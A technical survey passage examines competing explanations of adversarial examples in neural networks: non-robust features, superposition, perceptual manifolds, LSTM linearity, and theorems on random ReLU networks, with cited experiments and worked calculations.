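Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial directions help predict the label. They argue that image datasets contain predictive patterns that people can't see, and that networks learn them because training rewards only accuracy. In their account, an attacker only has to alter these patterns to change the network's prediction.

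They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted to average zero over the data. The two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

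A small change to the earlier example shows why a network would learn such a feature. Let v average +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and leave everything else unchanged. The most accurate classifier then uses the sign of u + 100v. It classifies 92.1% of inputs correctly, eight points more than is possible with u alone, but its boundary is only 0.02 from the average input of each class. The boundary tilts because v is informative, so more training data would not straighten it. Tanay and Griffin accepted that adversarial examples could accompany a gain in accuracy, but they suspected that those of deep networks come from overfitting.

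To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labeled a cat. They then trained new networks on the altered images and their new labels, and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
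|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nearly every label in the altered datasets looks wrong to a person, yet the networks learned enough from that data to classify new, correctly labelled images.

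The fixed rule gave every image of one class the same new label, for instance labeling every dog "cat". A network that learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would therefore have misclassified them as cats on the test. To reach 43.7%, the actual network had to learn from the perturbations, even though the visible content favored a different answer.

This version also addresses an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in the online journal *Distill*. He showed that when the new labels are random, the perturbations can carry faint traces of robust features, which would help a little on the test. Under the fixed rule, however, the robust features in the images point to the wrong class. Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new networks were merely copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this copying is what they had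 in mind, because copied features could help on clean images only if they were useful there.

Preetum Nakkiran's comment limits the conclusion. He constructed adversarial examples that didn't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He also built an artificial dataset on which networks became vulnerable only if they overfitted or some labels were wrong. Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say that they never meant to rule out adversarial examples caused by flaws in a model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) says that sceptics failed to refute the experiments and instead replicated and extended them. That is a fair description of the experiments' record, but Nakkiran's cases suggest that overfitting could also be a cause.

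### Data or architecture

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded how its last hidden layer responded to each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the layer responded in nearly the same way, and labeled the result with the training image's label. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate on the original test set and far more robust than usual. When they built the images with a non-robust network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images.

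So the same architecture and training procedure can produce either a fragile network or a much sturdier one, depending on the data. This rules out any claim that an architecture makes a network vulnerable regardless of its training data, including the claim that ReLU networks are vulnerable simply because they were designed to be close to linear. Near-linearity may still be part of the cause, because a network trained on the filtered images may also have learned a less steep or differently curved function. Making the filtered images also required adversarial training, which had already selected the robust features.

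Engstrom and colleagues deny that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that lead to such examples. If so, changing an architecture could protect a network by making those features harder to learn, whether or not it made the network less linear.

When Ilyas and colleagues turn to theory, their example is itself linear. They consider two classes of normally distributed inputs with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best classifier goes by the sign of

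x · Σ⁻¹μ,

which is an ordinary weighted sum. It divides by the variance, so it gives a large weight to any informative direction in which the data vary little. That is where the weight of 100 on v came from, as 0.01 divided by a variance of 0.0001. A change in v that looks tiny to a person, or to an attacker measuring Euclidean length, is large compared with how much v normally varies.

Adversarial training in this model does not change the class averages, but it makes the classifier overestimate the variance in every direction. The effect is greatest where the true variance is small. For one modest setting of their formula, the assumed variance of v rises from 0.0001 to 0.011, while that of u rises only from 1 to 1.02. The weight on v drops from 100 to 0.9, the distance to the boundary grows from 0.02 to 0.74, and accuracy falls back to about 84%. The classifier is exactly linear both before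 and after adversarial training.

### Superposition

Non-robust features explain why a network would respond to patterns that people can't see. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the weakness in how a network stores its features. Many interpretability researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, and of the layer's state as a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is active. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than n features, with overlapping directions.

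Three features represented in a plane interfere with one another. The best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, so activating one lowers the reading of each of the others by half the strength of the active feature. A ReLU unit sets these false readings to zero because they are negative. Where the overlaps are positive, the network can learn a threshold that cancels small false readings. This works as long as few features are active at once, which is usually true of natural inputs. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all shift the reading of one target feature in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

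Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them through a ReLU layer. Such a network represents more features when each one appears less often in the data. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time, and attacked each network with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Networks that represented more features per hidden unit were generally more vulnerable, and with one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. However, vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

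Making features rarer changes the data as well as the packing, which confounds this comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that the confounder should, if anything, hide the effect they found. They also ran the experiment in reverse, holding the data fixed and applying adversarial training, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features packed into them. These networks were often more robust than their packing alone would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter too.

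For real networks they have only indirect evidence, because nobody can yet control superposition in them. They applied sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few active features at a time, to versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained to different degrees. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in the more robust networks. This would be expected if those networks had less superposition, but reconstruction accuracy is only a proxy for superposition.

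In the network's last stage, clean images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, FGSM images 128, and images from an iterative attack 351. In the first layer, FGSM images activated the most features, with 46, compared with 40 for the iterative attack and 36 for clean images. The gap between the two attacks in the last stage suggests that the iterative attack's later gradients matter a great deal in the deeper layers.

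Superposition still needs a good deal of linearity. It treats features as directions that add, and the attack works through the same kind of sum as in the dot-product argument. Under superposition, a network has harmful weights because they save space. The toy networks all had the same ReLU layer, so differences in design can't explain why some were more vulnerable than others.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They explain the relabelling experiment by saying that the perturbations contain overlapping traces of features the original network uses, so a new network can learn from them. If so, there is less need to explain the result by useful patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* makes the weaker claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary,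 and that it may matter most when a network is short of capacity. Logistic regression on 3s and 7s supports the weaker claim. It computes a single score and has no other features to overlap with it, yet FGSM fools it almost every time.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability. Most images in an ordinary network's manifold for "cat" look like noise. If the manifold spreads through nearly all of image space, any picture of a dog will lie close to some part of it.

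To sample a manifold, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90% sure of the class. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, and variances of 1 and 0.1 give only 1.2, because the second direction contributes little.

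CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. A standard network that classified 94.78% of clean images correctly, but none under attack, had manifolds of about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of a single class spread over about 10. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the manifolds had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. The results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, where a string of random letters had a manifold about as large as that of "a photo of a bedroom".

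They also derive how dimension affects distance when the manifold is a simple ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid has d dimensions in a D-dimensional space, the perpendicular part of the squared distance averages (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, that is 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060. The total squared distance, which includes the part along the ellipsoid's own directions, drops from about 500 to about 50. Even 50 is much larger than a normal attack produces, since changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of 3. The toy model therefore shows that distance falls as the manifold's dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

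Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional manifolds that lay further from random noise. The manifolds of the most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, with between 80 and 140 dimensions, the samples were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer.

These are correlations, and the sampling method may produce some of them. The samples start as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples stay close to the original noise and have a participation ratio close to 3,072, whatever the shape of the whole manifold. High dimension and short distance may then both measure the same sensitivity. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from real images and found a similar pattern,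 but that doesn't show whether dimension and distance reflect different properties.

They consider the linear explanation incomplete because iterative attacks outperform single-step ones, which suggests that local nonlinearity matters. This is evidence against exact linearity but not against near-linearity. A linear classifier also has manifolds of the kind they describe. Logistic regression assigns a class more than 90% probability whenever its score exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2, and these inputs fill one whole side of a flat boundary. Near-linearity could therefore be one reason a network has huge manifolds. Shrinking them to a few dimensions takes nonlinear units, such as RBF units, whose response fades in every direction.

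The half-black and half-white images are also a problem for this account, because they show that a manifold can be very large and still lie far from the images of interest. The set of noisy pictures that the linear classifier labels "white" is enormous and extends in nearly all of the 10,000 dimensions, but a half-black image has to change visibly before it gets that label.

None of the rival explanations requires networks to be highly nonlinear, and all are compatible with a modest linear explanation in which near-linearity helps small input changes add up. The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about what happens when a network is made more or less linear. The predictions below assume that training data and accuracy stay the same.

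| Account | If the network becomes more linear | If the network becomes less linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | More vulnerable, unless its slope also falls | Less vulnerable |
| Boundary tilting | No change unless the boundary tilts differently | No change, or worse if the extra flexibility leads to overfitting |
| Non-robust features | No change while it relies on the same features | Less vulnerable only if it stops relying on non-robust features |
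| Superposition | Unclear, since false readings become harder to filter but packing also becomes less worthwhile | Less vulnerable only if features overlap less |
| Perceptual manifolds | At least as vulnerable, since the manifolds stay large | Less vulnerable only if the manifolds shrink |

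## Whether an LSTM is a linear or a nonlinear design

Comparing more linear networks with less linear ones requires agreement on which are which, and researchers disagree about LSTMs. Goodfellow and colleagues counted them, like ReLU and maxout networks, as "intentionally designed" to be very linear. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found that a single-step attack could not make a speech recognizer produce a transcription of their choosing. They attributed this to "a large degree of non-linearity" in the output, introduced by the conversion of the sound into MFCCs, a compact summary of short stretches of audio, and by "the depth of many rounds of LSTMs".

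Neither paper tests an LSTM by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues mention LSTMs in one sentence, and the recognizer that Carlini and Wagner attacked had several other nonlinear parts. The LSTM's equations settle some of the disagreement, and experiments on trained recurrent networks help with the rest.

### How an LSTM updates its memory

An LSTM passes two vectors from each time step to the next. The cell state c(t) is its memory, and h(t) is its output, which also goes to the next layer. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard equations. Without an optional set of connections from the cell state to the gates, they are

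f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + R_f h(t−1) + b_f)

i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + R_i h(t−1) + b_i)

o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + R_o h(t−1) + b_o)

g(t) = tanh(W_g x(t) + R_g h(t−1) + b_g)

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)).

Training sets the matrices W and R and the vectors b. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

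The vector g(t) holds new content that the network could write into memory. The input gate i(t) controls how much of it gets written, and the forget gate f(t) controls how much of the old memory survives. A coordinate of the memory keeps its old value when f = 1 and i = 0, and loses it when f = 0. The output gate o(t) controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the cell to keep the error signal from shrinking or exploding as training sends it backwards through the time steps. In a unit connected only to itself, each step multiplies this signal by w · φ′, where w is the weight of that connection and φ′ is the slope of the unit's activation function, φ. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its size within ten steps. If the product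 stays above 1, the signal explodes. The signal keeps its size only if w · φ′ = 1 at every step, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conclude that φ must be linear. They chose φ(s) = s and w = 1, and reported that LSTMs could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

The phrase "intentionally designed" is accurate for the linear unit at the centre of the LSTM cell. But a purely linear unit stores every input it receives, and the same incoming weight has to let useful inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber resolved this conflict with gates that multiply the signal.

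The original LSTM had only input and output gates. With no forget gate, its memory was a running sum, c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t). Greff and colleagues recount that a later paper introduced the forget gate so the network could reset its memory. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the original design, which is closer to linear in this respect than the LSTMs most people have used since.

The original training method also favoured the linear route. It stopped the error signal wherever it would have passed back to an earlier step through a gate or the new content. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could train this way because the signal still flowed freely along the cell state. An attacker who wants the true gradient with respect to the input has to include the routes through the gates and new content, since a change to the input travels along them too.

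The nonlinear parts also matter for accuracy. Greff and colleagues trained the standard LSTM and eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and music. Across 5,400 runs, the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state before output were the most critical components.

### What remains linear when the gates are fixed

Applying the update repeatedly shows what the final memory contains. For one coordinate of the cell state after T steps,

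c(T) = f(T) ··· f(1) · c(0) + the sum over t of f(T) ··· f(t+1) · i(t) · g(t).

If the gates are fixed numbers, the LSTM's memory is a weighted sum of its initial value and everything the network has written to it since. Doubling one g(t) doubles its contribution, and contributions from different steps add. This is why people call the memory linear.

The gates aren't fixed, however. Each depends on the current input and the previous output, so changing x(1) changes the gates at step 1, which changes h(1), which changes every gate at step 2, and so on. The initial memory is multiplied by T forget gates, all of which can change with the input. Even if the gates were fixed, the map from input to output would still contain the tanh that produces g(t) and the tanh applied to the cell state.

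A ReLU network also multiplies its signals by numbers that depend on the input, but those numbers are 0 or 1 and stay constant within a linear region, so the network responds exactly linearly to a small enough change in the input. A sigmoid gate's value changes whenever its input does, so an LSTM generally has no region where it is exactly linear. But the linear explanation only requires the LSTM to be nearly linear over changes the size of an adversarial perturbation, and it may still be.

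### The Jacobian of one step and of many steps

The Jacobian of one step is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. It has four blocks because the state has two parts. Write D[v] for the diagonal matrix with the vector v on its diagonal, and let products inside the brackets be coordinate by coordinate. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ) and the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the chain rule gives

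∂c(t)/∂c(t−1) = D[f(t)]

∂c(t)/∂h(t−1) = D[c(t−1) f(t)(1 − f(t))] R_f + D[g(t) i(t)(1 − i(t))] R_i + D[i(t)(1 − g(t)²)] R_g

∂h(t)/∂c(t−1) = D[o(t)(1 − tanh² c(t)) f(t)]

∂h(t)/∂h(t−1) = D[tanh(c(t)) o(t)(1 − o(t))] R_o + D[o(t)(1 − tanh² c(t))] ∂c(t)/∂h(t−1).

The top block, D[f(t)], is the linear memory route. The 1996 training method discarded the routes in the second and fourth blocks, which run through the gates and the new content back to the previous output. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), an introduction to forecasting chaotic systems, gives a similar formula but puts the current cell state in the forget-gate term. This looks like a mistake, because the forget gate multiplies the previous cell state, as in Greff and colleagues' backpropagation formulas.

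Call the full one-step matrix J(t). The effect of a tiny change in the state at step t on the state at step T is the product

J(T) · J(T−1) ··· J(t+1).

The effect of a change in the input x(t) is this product multiplied on the right by the derivative of the state at step t with respect to x(t). That derivative has the same form as the second and fourth blocks, with W in place of R.

If all the recurrent matrices R were zero, the cell-state part of the product would reduce to f(T) ··· f(t+1). In a linear recurrence, J would be the same matrix for every input, so the attacker could compute the product once and rely on it at any distance from the original input. In an LSTM, each J(t) depends on the gates and the cell state, so a perturbation also changes the matrices the attacker used to predict its effect.

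### A forget gate over 100 steps

Take one coordinate of the memory with a forget gate of 0.98 and write nothing new. After 100 steps, 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.133 of the memory is left. The gate's pre-activation, meaning the weighted sum inside the sigmoid, is ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89. Now shift this pre-activation by the same amount s at every step. Because the slope of the sigmoid is f(1 − f), the gradient predicts that the remaining memory will be

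0.98¹⁰⁰ · (1 + 100 · 0.02 · s).

| Shift at every step | Left after 1 step | Predicted | Left after 100 steps | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.005 | −0.133 |
| −0.5 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.037 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| +0.5 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.292 | 0.265 |

For a shift of −0.5, the gradient's prediction for a single step is almost exact. Over 100 steps, the gradient predicts that the memory will vanish completely, but 0.037 of it remains. For a shift of −1, it predicts that the memory will change sign, which is impossible because the gates that multiply it are positive.

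In the row for −0.05, the recurrence is just as long, but the gradient is off by less than 1%. Many steps don't make an LSTM strongly nonlinear unless the attack moves the gates far enough. How far a real attack moves them depends on the trained weights and the size of the perturbation, which the equations alone don't determine.

Nonlinearity doesn't protect the memory in this example. A shift of −0.5 lowers each gate only from 0.98 to about 0.967, but it erases 72% of the memory that would otherwise have survived. The small changes multiply into a large one, much as they would add up to a large one in a linear unit. The gradient overestimates this loss and underestimates the effect of an upward shift, but it gives the right direction for both.

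### Trained networks that behave almost linearly

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how trained recurrent networks decide whether a review is positive or negative. They trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each kind of network. These are states that hardly change when the network receives no input.

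In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these fixed points lay close to a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The state's position on the line was therefore a running total of the evidence, which the final layer converted into a prediction. The other networks and datasets showed the same pattern, with few exceptions.

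Near a fixed point h*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the network with its first-order approximation,

h(t) − h* ≈ J_rec · (h(t−1) − h*) + J_inp · x(t),

where J_rec and J_inp are the Jacobians for the previous state and the input. A word that comes k steps before the end then contributes (J_rec)^k · J_inp · x to the final state, and the contributions of all the words add. The eigenvalues of J_rec determine how long each contribution lasts. An eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 gives a time constant of 1/|ln λ| steps, or about 50 steps for 0.98. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant on the order of 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. The network had thus learned something close to the running sum that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built into the original cell.

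To test the approximation, the researchers compared one step of the full LSTM with one step of the linear version at the nearest fixed point. The typical error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. A small error on this measure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the state moves so slowly along the line that even predicting no movement could score well. Over many steps, the linear version's errors accumulated and its path drifted away from the full LSTM's. It was also a much worse classifier.

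A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task needs little nonlinearity, and the approximation must have failed for another reason. On IMDB, a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, beat the LSTM with 88.5% accuracy to 86.9%. The failure supports Carlini and Wagner's suspicion that small departures from linearity build up over many rounds. But the failure probably exaggerates the problem for an attacker, who linearizes around the actual input and changes it slightly. The failed classifier was linearized around an empty input and then applied to whole reviews.

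Sentiment is also an easy case for the linear view, because counting good and bad words classifies most reviews correctly. Speech recognition may require more interaction between neighbouring inputs, so near-linearity on reviews may not carry over to speech. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a study of classifiers that identify what a user wants, draws on the same account of recurrent networks and describes how it extends to several classes. For N classes, the stable states form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

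### How gates make context multiply

A running total can't handle "not bad", in which one word reverses the effect of the next. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the mechanism that lets recurrent networks handle such phrases. They mainly studied a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, trained on Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words in each review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

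They measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the matrix that determines how the network responds to the next word. Most words changed it very little. Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" changed it a lot, by pushing the state sideways off the line for several steps. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo described the change with a short formula:

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + the sum over p of ((h − h*) · m_p) A_p.

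Here each m_p is a direction in which the state can leave the line, and each A_p is a fixed matrix. One term captured 83% of the variation in J_inp across these modifier words, two captured 96% and three 98%. The effect of the next word is J_inp multiplied by that word's input vector, so it contains the product of a number set by "not" and a vector set by "bad". This product is linear in either word when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

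A gradient computed on the original sentence gives the wrong sign for the effect of "bad" once an attacker inserts "not" before it. The same can happen with continuous inputs if a change early in the sequence alters the gates that later changes pass through. The first-order approximation leaves out all such interactions.

The nonlinear part was small in this task but useful. Adding decaying modifier effects to a bag-of-words model raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. A recurrent network without gates reached 92.96% and hardly responded to modifiers. The LSTM responded to them much as the GRU did, though the 98% figure is for the GRU. This is evidence that, in practice, gates let one input change the network's response to another as well as preserving memory.

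### Chaos and stability

A dynamical system is chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow quickly while the states themselves stay within bounds. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures the average rate of this growth, so the gap between two nearby paths grows roughly like e^(λt). Researchers compute λ from the product of one-step Jacobians. The theoretical paper *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) points out that a system can be chaotic only if λ is positive.

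A linear recurrence can't be chaotic. It multiplies the gap between two trajectories by the same matrix wherever they are, so a gap that grows exponentially grows without limit, whereas chaotic trajectories stay bounded. Chaos in an LSTM would therefore prove that its recurrence, including the path through the memory, is nonlinear when the gates can vary.

Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, found that tiny differences between states can grow large in an LSTM with two units, fairly large random weights and no input. They started it from 100,000 states, each within 10⁻⁷ of the same point in every coordinate. After 200 steps, the states had spread over essentially all the states the network visits in the long run. Two nearby paths separated strongly after about 50 steps. If their gap grew from 10⁻⁷ to about 1 in that time, it grew by roughly 38% per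 step.

An LSTM with 228 units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, was also chaotic when its input was set to zero. When the input was real text, even paths of the network's state that started far apart came together after about 70 steps. By then the incoming words determined the state, regardless of where it had started.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos in the 300-unit LSTMs they trained on *Anna Karenina*. They followed 15,000 paths in each setting. When they fed each predicted word back in as the next input, every path ended in a repeating cycle. With no input, every path settled at a single point. They reproduced chaos with certain weights that other researchers had used, but concluded that it doesn't occur in realistic networks.

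That conclusion is too broad for a study of one book, particularly as Laurent and von Brecht had found chaos in a trained network. The test also concerns long-run behavior, and a path can be very sensitive for hundreds of steps before it settles into a cycle. After 40 rounds of training, the LSTM's cycles averaged about 4,000 words. But both groups agree on the more relevant point that a zero-input experiment is a poor guide to how a network behaves on real data.

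*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) helps explain these differences by analysing large networks with random weights and two gates. One gate sets how fast each unit updates, much like the forget gate, and can make the network preserve its state for long periods without precisely tuned parameters. The other scales each unit's output and can make the network unstable. In some conditions, a constant input makes a stable network abruptly chaotic, although input usually has a stabilising effect.

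*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that, in random LSTMs, a larger forget-gate bias lowers the largest Lyapunov exponent and brings many others close to zero. Random input also reduced chaos. An exponent near zero means that a disturbance neither grows nor fades quickly, which is the kind of memory the LSTM was designed to have. The paper leaves open how far results for random networks apply to trained ones.

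A stable network can still be nonlinear, though. Laurent and von Brecht also designed a gated network that can never be chaotic, because without input its state always decays to zero. It is nonlinear because it has sigmoid gates and tanh functions like those of an LSTM. It predicted words almost as well as an LSTM of the same size, with a perplexity of 106.3 on the Penn Treebank compared with the LSTM's 105.1 (lower is better).

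Chaos does affect the range over which a gradient is useful. If gaps between nearby states grow by 38% per step, only a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷ or less stays small for 50 steps, and the first-order approximation breaks down soon after the perturbation stops being small. In a stable network driven by real data, the effects of early changes fade, so the approximation can hold for much larger perturbations. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023), a study of LSTMs trained on chaotic systems, computes these growth rates for networks that take their own predictions as input. Those rates don't apply directly to a classifier or speech recognizer, which receives outside input at every step.

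### What each side can claim

Goodfellow and colleagues are right that linearity was intended in the LSTM's design. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the memory cell linear so that error signals would survive over long periods, and trained LSTMs can use it as a nearly linear running sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about attacks requires the network to be nearly linear from input to output. A linear memory cell is not enough for that, because the input also controls the gates that multiply the memory. LSTMs are also an awkward example because Goodfellow and colleagues describe sigmoid networks as more nonlinear than ReLU networks, and every LSTM cell contains three sigmoids and two tanh functions.

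Carlini and Wagner are right that repeated gating can make the output strongly nonlinear in the input. But they overstate the role of depth when they refer to "many rounds", because after 100 rounds with fixed gates the memory is still exactly linear in what the network writes to it, and with slightly perturbed gates it is still nearly linear. The recognizer in their experiment also computed MFCCs before the LSTM and scored whole transcriptions after it, so we can't tell from a failed single-step attack how much of the nonlinearity came from the LSTM. They call their evidence preliminary.

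One could separate these causes by measuring a trained LSTM's linearization error with respect to its input features, around real inputs and at the perturbation sizes that attacks use. Repeating the measurement on increasingly long sequences would show whether the error grows with the number of steps, as Carlini and Wagner suppose, or stays small because the gate values hardly change.

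## How linear networks are over the distance an attack travels

The linear explanation requires the output of any vulnerable network, not only an LSTM, to stay close to the linear approximation given by its gradient over the whole distance an attack covers. Mathematicians have proved that large networks with random weights behave this way with high probability. But training changes those weights, and measurements on trained networks are less favourable to the explanation.

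### A random network with one hidden layer

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ · x)).

Here ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Each weight vector w has random coordinates with mean zero and variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has length √d, as it would if every coordinate were about 1 in size. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

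With this scaling, each w · x is typically about 1 in size. The output adds k terms with random signs, so their sum is typically about √k times the size of one term, and the factor 1/√k cancels this growth. For ReLU units the output has a variance of 1/2, so it is typically about 0.7 above or below zero, regardless of the number of inputs and units.

The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ′(w₁ · x)w₁ + … + aₖψ′(wₖ · x)wₖ).

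For ReLU units, ψ′ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. About half the units are on, and the squared length of the gradient averages 1/2, so the output changes by about 0.7 per unit of distance along the gradient. A typical output is 0.7, so a step of length 1 brings it to zero and a slightly longer step flips its sign. If d is 10,000, the input has length 100, so the attack changes it by about 1% of its length.

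This calculation assumes the gradient stays roughly the same along the step. A ReLU unit's slope changes only where w · x crosses zero. A step of length 1 typically shifts w · x by 1/√d, or 0.01, so only units whose w · x was already very close to zero can switch on or off, which is about 3 units in 1,000.

In a network with a million hidden units, about 3,000 units would switch, so the path would cross about 3,000 boundaries between linear regions. But each switch changes the gradient by a vector only 0.001 long, and these vectors point in unrelated directions, so together they change the gradient by about 0.056, or 8% of its length. By a rough calculation, the error in the predicted output is below 1%, so the network is almost linear over the length of the attack.

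Bubeck and colleagues give a condition for how much the gradient can change without making an attack fail. If the gradient everywhere within reach of the step differs from the starting gradient by at most a fraction r of the starting gradient's length, then the true change in output is within a fraction r of the predicted change. If r is 0.1, the attacker loses at most a tenth of the expected effect. A slightly longer step makes up for that loss, so the attack can still work when the gradient varies a fair amount.

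They call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. For ReLU networks, they add that the attacker could use the direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ instead of the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same perturbation, added or subtracted, would flip the output for most inputs.

### How general the theorems are

Daniely and Schacham proved an earlier result of this kind in 2020. As Bubeck and colleagues describe it, repeated gradient steps find adversarial examples in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the width restriction was unnecessary, and later papers have removed most of it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks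 with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width.

| Result | Hidden layers | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | One or more | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d | Smooth |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Above about d · log² d, below about exp(d^0.24) | ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU |
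| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Any width that grows with d | Almost any continuous function |

Montanari and Wu show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier papers show it for every direction around the input. Linearity along the gradient is enough for an attack that takes one gradient step. Their result also covers infinitely wide networks, so extreme width doesn't make a random network safe.

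The conditions on the activation function are very loose, and the theorem for one hidden layer covers even units that square or cube their input. This counts against the part of the 2014 argument that traces adversarial examples to designers' choice of units that stay close to linear. In a large random network, the attack shifts each unit's input so little that even a strongly curved function is nearly linear over that range. This near-linearity comes from spreading the change over many units, so replacing ReLU with a sigmoid would not remove it. The theorem does not cover RBF units, because they respond to the distance from a template rather than to a weighted sum.

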